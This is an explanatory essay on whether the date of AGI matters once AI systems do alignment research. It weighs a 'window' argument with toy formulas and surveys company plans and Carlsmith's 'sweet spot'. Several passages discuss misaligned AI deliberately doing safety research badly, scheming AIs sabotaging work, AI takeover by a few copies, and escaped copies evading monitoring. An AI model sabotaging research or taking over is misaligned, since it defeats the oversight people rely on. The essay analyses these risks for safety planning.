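# Whether calendar time before AGI matters once AI systems do alignment research

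## The two arguments and the terms they use

In debates about AI risk, a timeline is the number of years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work human experts do. Many people who study these risks believe that a short timeline, one of a few years, makes catastrophe more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. Others reply that AI systems will do most of the important safety work, and that what matters is how long those systems have to do it before AI grows too powerful to control. A person who moves their forecast of AGI from 2045 to 2030 should become much more worried if the first view is right, but barely more worried if the second is.

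People also use the word AGI loosely, which makes forecasts hard to compare. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example in an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. On a panel she had joined the year before, the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. A few questions later, eight of the panellists expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on the tension, they switched to a much milder definition, under which AGI more or less exists already. A short timeline in that milder sense gives little cause for alarm, because the argument about risk concerns AGI in the strict sense.

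Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. It tries to prevent misalignment, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines as any AI behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Dangerous AI is a much narrower category that includes only AI that could disempower humanity if it tried, given the safeguards in place. Because the category depends on safeguards, the same model could be dangerous in a company with careless security but manageable in one that monitors it closely.

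### The ordinary case

The usual argument for fearing short timelines is that they leave less labour for alignment research. A thousand alignment researchers, for example, would supply five thousand researcher-years if AGI comes in five years and twenty thousand if it comes in twenty. The real gap would be wider, because the field could also recruit and train more people over twenty years. With less research done, developers are more likely to build dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it.

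Governments and the public lose time as well. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large top-tier research teams in fields that include AI itself. Its target date for publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development is 15 January 2027. The proposal might therefore appear at about the same time as the capability it addresses, and policymakers would still have to draft, debate and pass any law.

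Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that social institutions and alignment research can keep up. This supports the mechanism behind the ordinary case, since it assumes that fast progress takes away time that safety work needs. But Anthropic is concerned about the speed of progress once AI helps to build AI, and a person could share that concern without believing that AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2045.

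The arrival date could also matter because it affects which rival companies and countries are near the frontier at the time and how much warning the public gets.

### The window argument

The counterargument turns on one stretch of time, the window, which opens when AI can do a large share of useful alignment research and closes when dangerous AI exists. Cotra and others call roughly the same period crunch time. The time before the window opens is the early years. The argument has four premises:

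1. AI systems will do most of the alignment work that bears on dangerous AI.
2. They can do that work only once they are capable enough.
3. The length of the window does not depend on the year in which AGI arrives.
4. People can rely on what the AI systems produce.

Therefore, moving the arrival date changes the risk little.

If AGI arrives later, the window opens and closes later by the same number of years. It lasts as long as before, AI systems still do most of the work in it, and people can still use the results. The delay adds time only before the window opens, and if premises 1 and 2 are true, that time contributes only a small part of the research that matters.

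The conclusion depends on all four premises. If people end up doing most of the work, the ordinary case for more time applies again, since people can start today. If much weaker AI can already do the work, extra years before AGI also allow more research done by AI, so the date matters again.

Premise 3 involves takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Takeoff speed depends heavily on AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the extreme form of this automation recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. The two ends of the window are connected because a system good enough to do alignment research can probably also help build the more capable system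 that closes the window. If an early arrival makes that process faster or slower, the window's length depends on the arrival date and premise 3 fails.

Premise 4 is about trust, because a misaligned system asked to do alignment research has a motive to do it badly. Cotra described how developers slow the work down if they check everything, but may hand the AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking.

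The argument also depends on there being a window, which requires AI to pass through what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, a range of capability in which AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. The conclusion compares the risk at different dates but does not establish how high it is at any of them. Cotra thinks the window may last a year or less, which she considers too little time to get everything in order. Someone who shares her estimate and accepts all four premises should expect the transition to be perilous, and equally so whether it happens in 2030 or 2045.

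### What the AI companies plan

Premise 1 is partly a forecast and partly a description of what the leading developers intend. OpenAI has held this plan longest and stated it most plainly. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike, then at OpenAI, described handing research over to AI one type of task at a time while the human researchers concentrated on the rest. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks so that the same staff could do up to a thousand times more research.

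His arithmetic also supports premise 2. If the tasks left to people set the pace, automating half of all tasks only doubles output, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten. The hundredfold gain requires automating 99 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, when AI can do nearly every part of the job.

OpenAI still has this aim. It announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. This system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wrote that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But it said that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it will not assume progress in alignment keeps pace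 with progress in capability. Its general statement on safety described using greater intelligence to align superintelligence as "not yet proven".

Anthropic gave a similar rationale in August 2026, when it published experiments in which Claude worked as an alignment researcher. It wrote that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important for safety research to keep pace. It expects that Claude may one day surpass the best human alignment researchers, and that the company might then want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

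Google DeepMind fits premise 1 less well. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for the company's AGI safety and alignment team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, said that the 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* remains the best statement of the team's overall vision. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, DeepMind contrasted its approach with OpenAI's, saying that automation can speed up alignment research but should be a supporting tool, not the central goal. The 2026 summary is consistent with that. The team does prepare for short timelines in which near-future Gemini models drive AI research themselves, and so it works on aligning those models. It also studies methods such as debate between AI systems, which could let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI, but this is a more modest use of AI than having it do most of the research.

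Cotra said that in all three companies' stated safety plans, AI systems take on a growing role in safety as they improve, and that some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a specific crunch time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarized this as every major AI company having the same safety plan, which is a stronger claim than hers. Premise 1 requires that AI do most of the relevant work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements come close to that, but DeepMind's do not.

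Stated intentions also leave open how much work AI will do. When Cotra gave the interview, no company had said what fraction of its AI labour would go to safety during crunch time. She thought the plan was most likely to fail because companies under pressure from competitors would never redirect that labour to safety. A company might have AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable human workers and assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. AI could then be doing most of the alignment research, as premise 1 requires, but the total could still be far too small to keep pace with everything else.

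### Risk, influence and choice of work

Arguments about short timelines often conflate three questions: how high the risk of catastrophe is if AGI comes soon, how much one person's work can change that risk, and what that person should work on. If AGI arrives in three years, a student who needs five years of training may be able to do nothing about it, however high the risk, while an engineer already at an AI company may have more influence than if it arrived at any other time. The window argument is about the level of risk, so a reader who accepts it still has to decide, for instance, whether to do alignment research now or prepare to supervise the AI systems that will do it later.

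Whether AGI's arrival date affects risk is easily confused with whether it should affect a researcher's choice of project. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) argued that the date should rarely affect that choice. He also wrote that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. His reasoning does not depend on AI doing the research.

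It depends on lead times. He estimated that, at any moment, a competent team could probably implement, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea in less than six months, but he allowed about 18 because planners are usually optimistic. If takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers should be improving their basic understanding and looking for better ideas, whether AGI is 10 years off or 100. If it is more than about five years away, his advice is to invest heavily in new people, whatever the exact date, because a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

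One commenter objected that some research, such as work on defining agency, becomes useful only after long work, so a person with a short timeline should avoid it. Wentworth saw this as a real disagreement. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from problems that block many approaches at once, so that each advance is useful along the way. Another commenter pointed out that timelines correlate with whether the first dangerous systems will resemble current ones, which matters a lot for research that might not carry over to a different design. Wentworth answered that researchers should then ask about the design directly. A third, Zach Stein-Perlman, warned that readers would slide from "not relevant to alignment research" to "not relevant", although people who work on policy find timelines quite useful for setting priorities.

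Wentworth made the same argument about takeoff speed. He wrote that it correlates with timelines because both depend on things like the design of the first system to take off, but that the date does not cause the speed. That may be a good reason to ignore the date when deciding what to study. But a correlation is enough to make the date relevant to estimating risk, because evidence that AGI is close would then also be evidence about how fast takeoff will be.

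Wentworth's advice depended on takeoff being more than 18 months away, and he noted in 2022 that most forecasters were very confident it was. OpenAI's target of March 2028 was about 18 months away when the company restated it in September 2026, and Anthropic's date of early 2027 is sooner. An automated researcher need not set off a takeoff at once. But for anyone who expects it to, the arrival date now falls within Wentworth's threshold, and his rule gives them a reason to put the best available ideas into practice instead of searching for better ones.

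## A simple model of how much safety work gets done in time

How far the window argument holds depends on how much alignment research people complete before the window opens, compared with how much people and AI systems complete inside it. A short formula sets the two side by side:

S = E + (h + u·m)·W

S is the total usable alignment research that exists when dangerous AI arrives, measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is what one human researcher produces in a year. E is the part that people complete in the early years. During the window, which lasts W years, h human researchers continue working and AI systems supply m researcher-years of labour per year. People can check and rely on only a fraction u of what the AI systems produce, the usable share, so AI labour adds u·m usable researcher-years per year.

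The model and all the numbers in the examples are illustrative. The numbers are round figures that show how the total responds to each assumption, not forecasts. The real values of u and W are open questions.

### Totals for an early and a late window

Suppose that 1,000 people do alignment research each year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety, plus 500 in non-technical work such as policy. One commenter noticed that the newer figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and inferred that the current count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, which would make the technical total 900 to 1,200. However, part of the upward revision came from a cruder way of filling in the early years.

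Suppose also that AI systems supply 100,000 researcher-years per year, that people can use half of the output, and that the window lasts one year. The window then yields 51,000 researcher-years, of which people contribute 1,000. If it opens in 3 years, the years before it add 3,000, for a total of 54,000. If it opens in 15 years, they add 15,000, for a total of 66,000. The later opening allows five times as much early work but raises the total by only about 22%.

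With these numbers, a year of early research adds about as much as one week of the window. Halving the window in the 3-year case removes 25,500 researcher-years, more than twice what twelve extra early years add. Anyone who accepts these inputs should therefore worry far more about the window's length than the arrival date, unless an early arrival also shortens the window.

The result changes if people can use only 2 per cent of what the AI systems produce. The window then yields 3,000 researcher-years, and the total is 6,000 if it opens in 3 years and 18,000 if it opens in 15. The later date gives three times as much research, and one early year adds as much as four months of the window.

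Only the product u·m enters the formula, so a shortage of AI labour has the same effect as a low usable share. The total is the same whether nobody commissions AI research or nobody can trust it. If the field had only the 100 workers' worth of AI labour in Cotra's example, and people could use half of the output, the totals would be 4,050 and 16,050, a fourfold difference.

Growth in the number of human researchers also makes the date of AGI matter again. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the technical workforce. If the field grew by 20 per cent a year from 1,000 researchers, it would have about 1,700 after 3 years and 15,400 after 15. With half of the AI output usable, the total usable work would be about 55,700 researcher-years in the first case and 144,400 in the second, a ratio of 2.6. In the 15-year case, people do nearly twice as much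 of this work as the AI systems. But that requires fifteen years of uninterrupted growth, and the field could run out of money or recruits well before then.

The formula also counts every human researcher-year equally, regardless of when it happens. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this in an essay on the timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk. People who work on a distant threat may pick the wrong problem, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that early work on building the field, or on pointing it in a better direction, produces ten times as much value.

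With these weights, the later date gives only 2 per cent more research if an early researcher-year counts for a tenth, and 2.5 times as much if it counts for ten. Ord was writing about threats that he expected to be 25 to 35 years away, so the nearsightedness discount should be larger for work done 15 years before the window than for work done 3 years before it. The early years can therefore matter a great deal even when most of their direct research goes out of date, provided people spend enough of the time on recruiting, training and choosing directions.

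### From work done to risk

Twelve thousand extra researcher-years could make all the difference or none, depending on how many the problem requires. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt, also then at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason without knowing the requirement. He treats a problem as having a threshold: people solve it completely once they have put in enough resources, and not at all before that. If they have little idea even of the order of magnitude, they can treat each factor of ten within some plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold. With x and y as the bottom and top of the range, and z as the work done,

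chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose the amount of alignment research needed is between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the four tenfold ranges then has a 25 per cent chance of containing the amount needed. This fits Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty, that no tenfold range should hold more than 30 per cent of the probability. Within this range, every doubling of total work adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years or from 500,000 to a million.

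| Assumptions (one-year window) | Total if it opens in 3 years | Total if it opens in 15 years | Ratio | Gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI researcher-years, half usable | 54,000 | 66,000 | 1.2 | 2 points (43% to 45%) |
| The same, human field grows 20% a year | 55,700 | 144,400 | 2.6 | 10 points (44% to 54%) |
| 100,000 AI researcher-years, 2% usable | 6,000 | 18,000 | 3.0 | 12 points (19% to 31%) |
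| 100 AI researcher-years, half usable | 4,050 | 16,050 | 4.0 | 15 points (15% to 30%) |

The gain depends only on the ratio between the two totals, as long as both stay inside the range. The percentages are chances of finishing the research in time. They equal the chances of avoiding catastrophe only if developers use the results and unfinished research always leads to catastrophe.

Halving the window lowers the chance of success from 43 to 36 per cent, assuming half of the AI output is usable and the human field stays constant. This seven-point loss is about three times the gain from twelve more early years. Because returns are logarithmic, a huge increase in AI labour also does less than people might expect. Ten times as much work of every kind would raise the chance of success by 25 points, a large gain that would still leave a substantial chance of failure.

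Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the same logic to AI arriving within 20 years and AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He asked five researchers how many times more work, adjusted for relevance, would be done in time in the later scenario than in the earlier one. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30, with a median of 10. On the scale above, a ratio of ten corresponds to 25 percentage points. His models do not include AI labour, which, on the window argument, would in effect reduce the ratio from about ten to nearly one.

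*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a much simpler guess. It puts the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning something like human extinction, at 50 per cent, and subtracts about one percentage point for each year of alignment research. Twelve years of research would then lower the risk by about 12 points. The yearly reduction is close to the table's result of about 0.9 points for a growing human field, and far above the 0.2 points for a constant field with plentiful AI labour. The constant rate rests on a guess that diminishing returns, a growing number of researchers and the increasing relevance of the work roughly cancel out. The model has no window in which research speeds up, so it is a version of the ordinary case.

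The even spread of probability over four factors of ten reflects ignorance about how much work the problem requires, and better information would change the answer. If the plausible range were only 10,000 to 1 million researcher-years, every gain in the table that falls inside it would double. If the problem were known to require 60,000, twelve years of early work would decide the outcome by raising the total from 54,000 to 66,000. If it were known to require 20,000, those twelve years would make no difference, because either total would be enough.

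Cotton-Barratt gives the general reasons why such knowledge makes the spread uneven. A problem may include a long, predictable part that nobody can skip, which sets a minimum difficulty. Or people may know a slow method that would work, which sets a maximum. Some problems may also have no solution, and any chance of that reduces every gain in the table.

### If early work and AI labour multiply

The formula adds early work to the work done in the window, so either can replace the other. It implies that 50,000 usable researcher-years of AI labour would be almost as useful in a world with no earlier alignment research as in one with decades of it. That is hard to believe if AI systems need people to have already worked out which questions to ask and what a good answer would look like.

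A version in which the two multiply is

S proportional to E^a · L^(1−a),

where L is all the usable labour done in the window, equal to (h + u·m)·W, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much early work matters. If a is 0.3, a 1 per cent increase in early work raises the result by about 0.3 per cent. Five times as much early work raises it by 5^0.3, or about 1.6 times.

That factor of 1.6 is the same however large L is. In the adding version, AI labour could far exceed the work done in the early years, so the ratio between a late and an early arrival approached 1 as AI labour grew. In the multiplying version, a million AI researchers would get 1.6 times as much done after fifteen early years as after three. On the logarithmic scale above, this corresponds to about 5 percentage points.

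Multiplying instead of adding does not always make the date matter more. With 2 per cent of AI output usable and a constant human field, the later date had a threefold advantage in the adding version, but its advantage in the multiplying version is still 1.6-fold. Multiplying does change how the date compares in importance with the window's length. Halving the window multiplies the result by 0.5^0.7, or about 0.62, which almost exactly cancels the benefit of five times as much early work. In the adding version with half the output usable, halving the window removed more than twice as much work as the early years supplied.

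There are reasons to expect early work to multiply later work to some extent. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, attention to a problem grows out of the attention it has already received, so a 1 per cent increase in the work done so far keeps the total 1 per cent higher from then on. Training people who go on to train others is an example of early work that scales up later work in this way. Cotton-Barratt considered the model's assumption extreme, and thought the truth probably lay between it and a model in which work today has no effect on future work.

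Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model with a similar structure. A funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and the two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness:

preparedness = (γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

R is research, I is influence, γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two add, and as ρ approaches 0 the expression becomes a product like the one above. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work raises it a little at first, a lot in the middle and a little again at the end. The model can also include a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend heavily on last-minute work. With their inputs, a six-month alarm in which the funder spends 10 per cent of its money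 improves the outcome by 36 per cent, and a one-year alarm in which it spends 20 per cent improves it by 56 per cent. But the model has about 40 free parameters, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for no longer than that.

With early work and window labour in place of R and I, enough AI labour can make the arrival date irrelevant if and only if ρ is above 0, because early work and AI labour can then replace each other well enough. At ρ = 0, a later date keeps the same advantage, 1.6 times in the example, however much labour the AI systems supply. Below 0, early work becomes a bottleneck. As AI labour grows, the result approaches a fixed multiple of E, so five times as much early work eventually gives five times the result.

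All of this assumes that h, u, m and W do not depend on the arrival date. If an early arrival changes any of them, the date also matters for that reason. Even if they are constant, the date can be ignored in the adding version only when the early arrival's total is large. Twelve extra years of 1,000 researchers add less than 10 per cent only if that total exceeds 120,000 researcher-years. In the example, it would reach only 104,000 even if all the AI output were usable. A reader might still ignore the remaining gap, because it changes the chance of success by barely more than one percentage point.

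In the multiplying version, the date stops mattering only if a is 0 or if extra years stop adding to the stock of early work. The second could happen because research goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that it loses about 3 per cent of its value a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 per cent. At 3 per cent, moving the window from 3 years away to 15 multiplies the final result by about 1.5, compared with 1.6 if research kept its full value. At 20 per cent, the stock levels off at five years' worth of work, and the multiplier falls to 1.25. Research on methods that AI developers soon abandon could lose its value even faster, in which case a later window would improve the final result very little.

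### Risks that build up during the wait

A later arrival also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers besides AI, some of which a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished step risks from state risks. People face a step risk once, during a transition such as building the first superintelligence, while a state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition and grows with every year spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid collision as an example of a state risk. Without efforts to deflect the asteroid, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029.

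The risk from AI is mainly a step risk, one that comes from making the transition, so waiting does not by itself increase it and may reduce it if people use the time for research. State risk, which accumulates over time, favours reaching AGI sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how the yearly fall in AI risk compares with the yearly risk from everything else.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its figures for state risk from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 per century each. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 1 in 10,000 in total. Together these risks come to roughly 0.003 per cent a year, some 300 times smaller than the paper's guess of one percentage point a year for the benefit of alignment research.

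Bostrom also judged state risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, raises an objection based on the absence of any visible alien civilization. At least one step between an ordinary star and a civilization that spreads through space must be very unlikely, and this step is known as the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, since that would spread visibly too. Something else would then be more dangerous than it looks, and it might happen before AI arrives. The argument relies on a disputed way of reasoning from the fact of one's own existence, and one reader of the notes replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

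Other new technologies give a stronger reason to hurry. *The Precipice* estimates the risk this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 from other dangers of human origin, which total about 8 per cent. These are largely step risks, since each depends on somebody developing a dangerous capability. But a society that already has an aligned superintelligence would probably be better prepared for them, so for the purpose of timing AI they can be treated as a risk that grows with each year of waiting. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 per cent a year. The true rate could be lower now and rise as the tools of synthetic biology spread.

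Humanity must survive both the wait and the transition, so the chance of a good outcome is the product of the two chances. With half of the AI output usable and a constant human field, twelve more years raise the chance of surviving the transition from 43 to 45 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile only if the other dangers amount to less than about 0.4 per cent a year, which is five times the estimate above. If the human field grows by 20 per cent a year, that threshold rises to about 1.8 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive as a loss from waiting, which makes the yearly loss far higher and would change the balance.

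The break-even rate falls as AI labour outweighs early work by a larger margin. In the extreme case where waiting adds nothing to the chance of a safe transition, any yearly risk makes an earlier arrival preferable. Someone who fully accepts the window argument, and who thinks an aligned superintelligence would protect against the other dangers, therefore has a reason to want AGI sooner.

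## Whether AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes dangerous

The formula in the previous section assumed that the window lasts for some time, which requires AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. If AI can disempower humanity as soon as it can do a large share of alignment research, W is zero, nobody gets to use the AI labour, and the total S is just E, the work people finished in the early years. The ordinary case for more time would then apply in full.

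### Two feedback loops and the sweet spot

Carlsmith describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help with the research that makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems then help even more. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can safely use to reduce the risks of AI, and that progress lets them safely use more capable systems for the same work. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. But if restraint stops capabilities from improving, the AI labour available to the safety loop stops improving too.

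He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI in the safety loop. AI could also find and fix weaknesses in the world's software, watch for rogue AI systems, or help develop cheap tests for engineered diseases. Such defences make a takeover harder, so a model that would be dangerous today might not be dangerous once they are in place.

AI systems are in the sweet spot if they could radically improve safety, provided people can get them to do the work, but have no way of disempowering humanity that stands a non-trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures in place. Whether they could disempower humanity depends on what they can do, whatever they want, so even a misaligned system can be in the sweet spot. People would then have to restrict it and check its work closely. Better countermeasures, which AI labour can help build, raise the capability level at which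 the sweet spot ends. The level at which it begins may differ from one use to another, since AI might help governments negotiate with each other before it can do alignment research.

Past the upper edge of the window, people depend on AI systems choosing not to take over. Carlsmith calls this range the spicy zone. The systems could still do useful alignment research there if their motives are good. The danger of a takeover is greater if a few copies of a model could succeed by many easy routes than if thousands would have to cooperate on one difficult plan.

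### How the range could be missing

Carlsmith is unsure whether humanity will benefit from a sweet spot in which AI can help with alignment but is not yet dangerous. AI might become dangerous at the same level of capability at which it becomes useful, or at a lower one. Seizing power and doing research require different skills. Dictators have taken over states without any talent for science, and a million fast copies of a system with a dictator's abilities might be more likely to take control than to solve alignment.

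The main reply is that a rogue AI would eventually want to build more capable successors that shared its goals, so it would have to solve the alignment problem for itself. A system able to take over and keep its position can therefore probably do alignment research as well. A long period in which AI is dangerous but not useful for alignment is thus unlikely, although a short one remains possible, since a system could take over first and deal with successors later. Safeguards also affect the comparison, because people will restrict and monitor an AI that does research for them, which slows it down, while an escaped copy would work without those restrictions.

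Even if the range exists, AI could cross it before anyone can make use of it, because the range is too narrow or progress is too fast. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that using AI for safety requires the period when AI is in this range to last at least six months or a year without any extraordinary effort to slow down, and that people must be able to notice it approaching. If AI goes from some threshold of generality to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, the plan fails, probably before anyone notices the threshold.

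Even if the range is wide enough, people might fail to get good safety work out of the AI systems. They may be unable to tell good work from bad, or misaligned systems may do capabilities research well and deliberately do safety research badly. Cotra pointed out that such systems would have the same motive to spoil work on biological defence, or on tools that help people reason, because all of this work would make a takeover harder. In the formula, W is then greater than zero but the usable share u is close to zero, so the total is nearly the same as if there had been no window.

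A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that each developer has its own sweet spot. Companies differ in how capable their models are and how well they guard them, and humanity's survival depends on all of the companies. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged elsewhere that there are several actors, and had left this out for simplicity. But the omission matters for the window argument, because the window can open as soon as the leading company has AI that can do the research, and it closes as soon as any company has a model that could take over despite that company's own safeguards. If several companies have similarly capable models, the least careful of them can close the window for everyone.

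### Which kind of research speeds up first

Even if AI stays harmless for a while, it may speed up AI R&D before it can help with alignment. Cotra described what she called an unlucky ordering, in which AI systems become extremely good at AI R&D and nothing else, not even safety research that closely resembles it. Wiblin found this slightly self-contradictory, because a system that can only improve the training of the next model is hardly dangerous. Cotra agreed that the danger would come at the last stage. In her scenario, the narrow systems might search through designs almost blindly, much as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without any broader understanding, and find one that quickly becomes far more general. Developers would have known for six months or a year that AI was speeding up AI R&D, but those systems could not have helped them with anything else.

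AI seems likely to speed up capabilities research first, because much of that research has a measurable target, such as how well a model predicts text or how much computing power it takes to train. Over a longer period, developers can also look at revenue. If a new training method fails, they can see that and try another.

Alignment research also has some measurable targets, such as how often a model cheats on its tests or flatters its users. But the central question is whether a model behaves well because it shares people's aims or because it is waiting for a chance to take over. Testing this directly would mean giving the model enough power to take over, and nobody could recover from a bad result, so researchers have to rely on indirect experiments and on human judgement of what those experiments mean. Judgement matters most in conceptual work, such as identifying new ways for AI to go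 wrong or arguing that a system is safe enough to use, where experts still disagree about which existing work is good. AI-produced errors may also be hard to find. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, optimization concentrates them among the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Commercial pressure might reduce this disadvantage. Companies want AI to do biology, medicine and engineering, where good work is also hard to judge, and the methods they develop for those fields could carry over to alignment. But a business can often wait and judge the outcome instead of the work. An investor could give an AI system starting capital, promise it a reward for a large profit, and spend a year checking for fraud before paying, without judging any of the system's individual decisions. That approach could automate much of the economy without making alignment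 research any easier to judge.

One forecaster estimated the order area by area, asking when AI would speed up each kind of research tenfold, so that ten years of progress at the present pace would take one year. The forecaster chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors:

- how short its tasks are
- how far it relies on routine engineering instead of new ideas
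- how much existing work AI systems could learn from
- how clearly researchers can tell success from failure
- whether progress is short of labour or of computing power
- how little a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers, could damage it
- how much AI companies want to automate it

The scores combine the forecaster's own judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each area's overall score is a weighted average of the seven factors, with the most weight on clarity of feedback and dependence on labour.

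| Research area | Side | Clear feedback | Short of labour, not computing power | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running models more cheaply | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Producing training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training (shaping a model after its main training) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
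| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (preventing harm from models that may be misaligned) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better methods for the main training run | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they cannot easily judge) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
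| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Capabilities areas score 6.45 on average and safety areas 5.21, and the forecast is that most capabilities areas will reach the tenfold speed-up before most safety areas do. Clear feedback alone puts capabilities research about 1.2 points ahead, but its greater need for computing power reduces that lead by about 1.1, since extra workers achieve little while their experiments wait for chips. Most of the remaining gap comes from the smaller factors of routine engineering, commercial interest and the risk of sabotage. The result is fairly robust within the model. Without the sabotage factor, capabilities research still leads by about 0.9 points, and the two averages would be equal only if the computing-power factor had more than twice its assigned weight.

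The inputs are much less certain. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and asked readers to take it lightly. The scores give an order but no dates, so a gap of 1.2 points could mean a month or several years. A single advance might also speed up every area at nearly the same time. One commenter argued that feedback on capabilities will get worse as AI improves, because finding out whether a model can do week-long tasks takes weeks, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. If that is right, safety research could catch up in the period that matters most.

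The table also supports Cotra's reply to the general worry, which is that much of safety research looks like ordinary machine-learning engineering, and that the people she knows who are getting big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. Testing for dangerous capabilities and AI control score nearly as high as producing training data and post-training, and higher than work on the main training run. Alignment theory scores far lower. Cotra expects AI to help less as work moves away from engineering towards policy or moral philosophy, although developers could use AI that is good at AI R&D to train systems for those tasks.

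Such a delay shortens the window but doesn't necessarily close it. Suppose AI takes over most capabilities research, takes over most alignment research six months later, and becomes dangerous six months after that. The window is then six months instead of a year. In the earlier example where half of the AI output was usable, halving the window lowered the chance of success by about seven percentage points. For theory and other conceptual work, the delay could last the whole year, and people would have to do most of that work themselves.

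### The case that humans must solve alignment first

Some people believe that AI labour will be unsafe, useless or both until humans have made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues as an example. They wrote in 2024 that the plan to align AI step by step with the help of AI gets the order wrong, because developers need aligned systems before they can safely and effectively use them for this work. They argued that every version of the plan relies at some point on unaligned systems solving the problem, without anybody explaining how.

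The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, is the best-known proponent of this kind of pessimism. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods. Its leaders went further in an early 2024 statement that Carlsmith cites, saying that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They said people should first enhance human cognition, for instance by uploading (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

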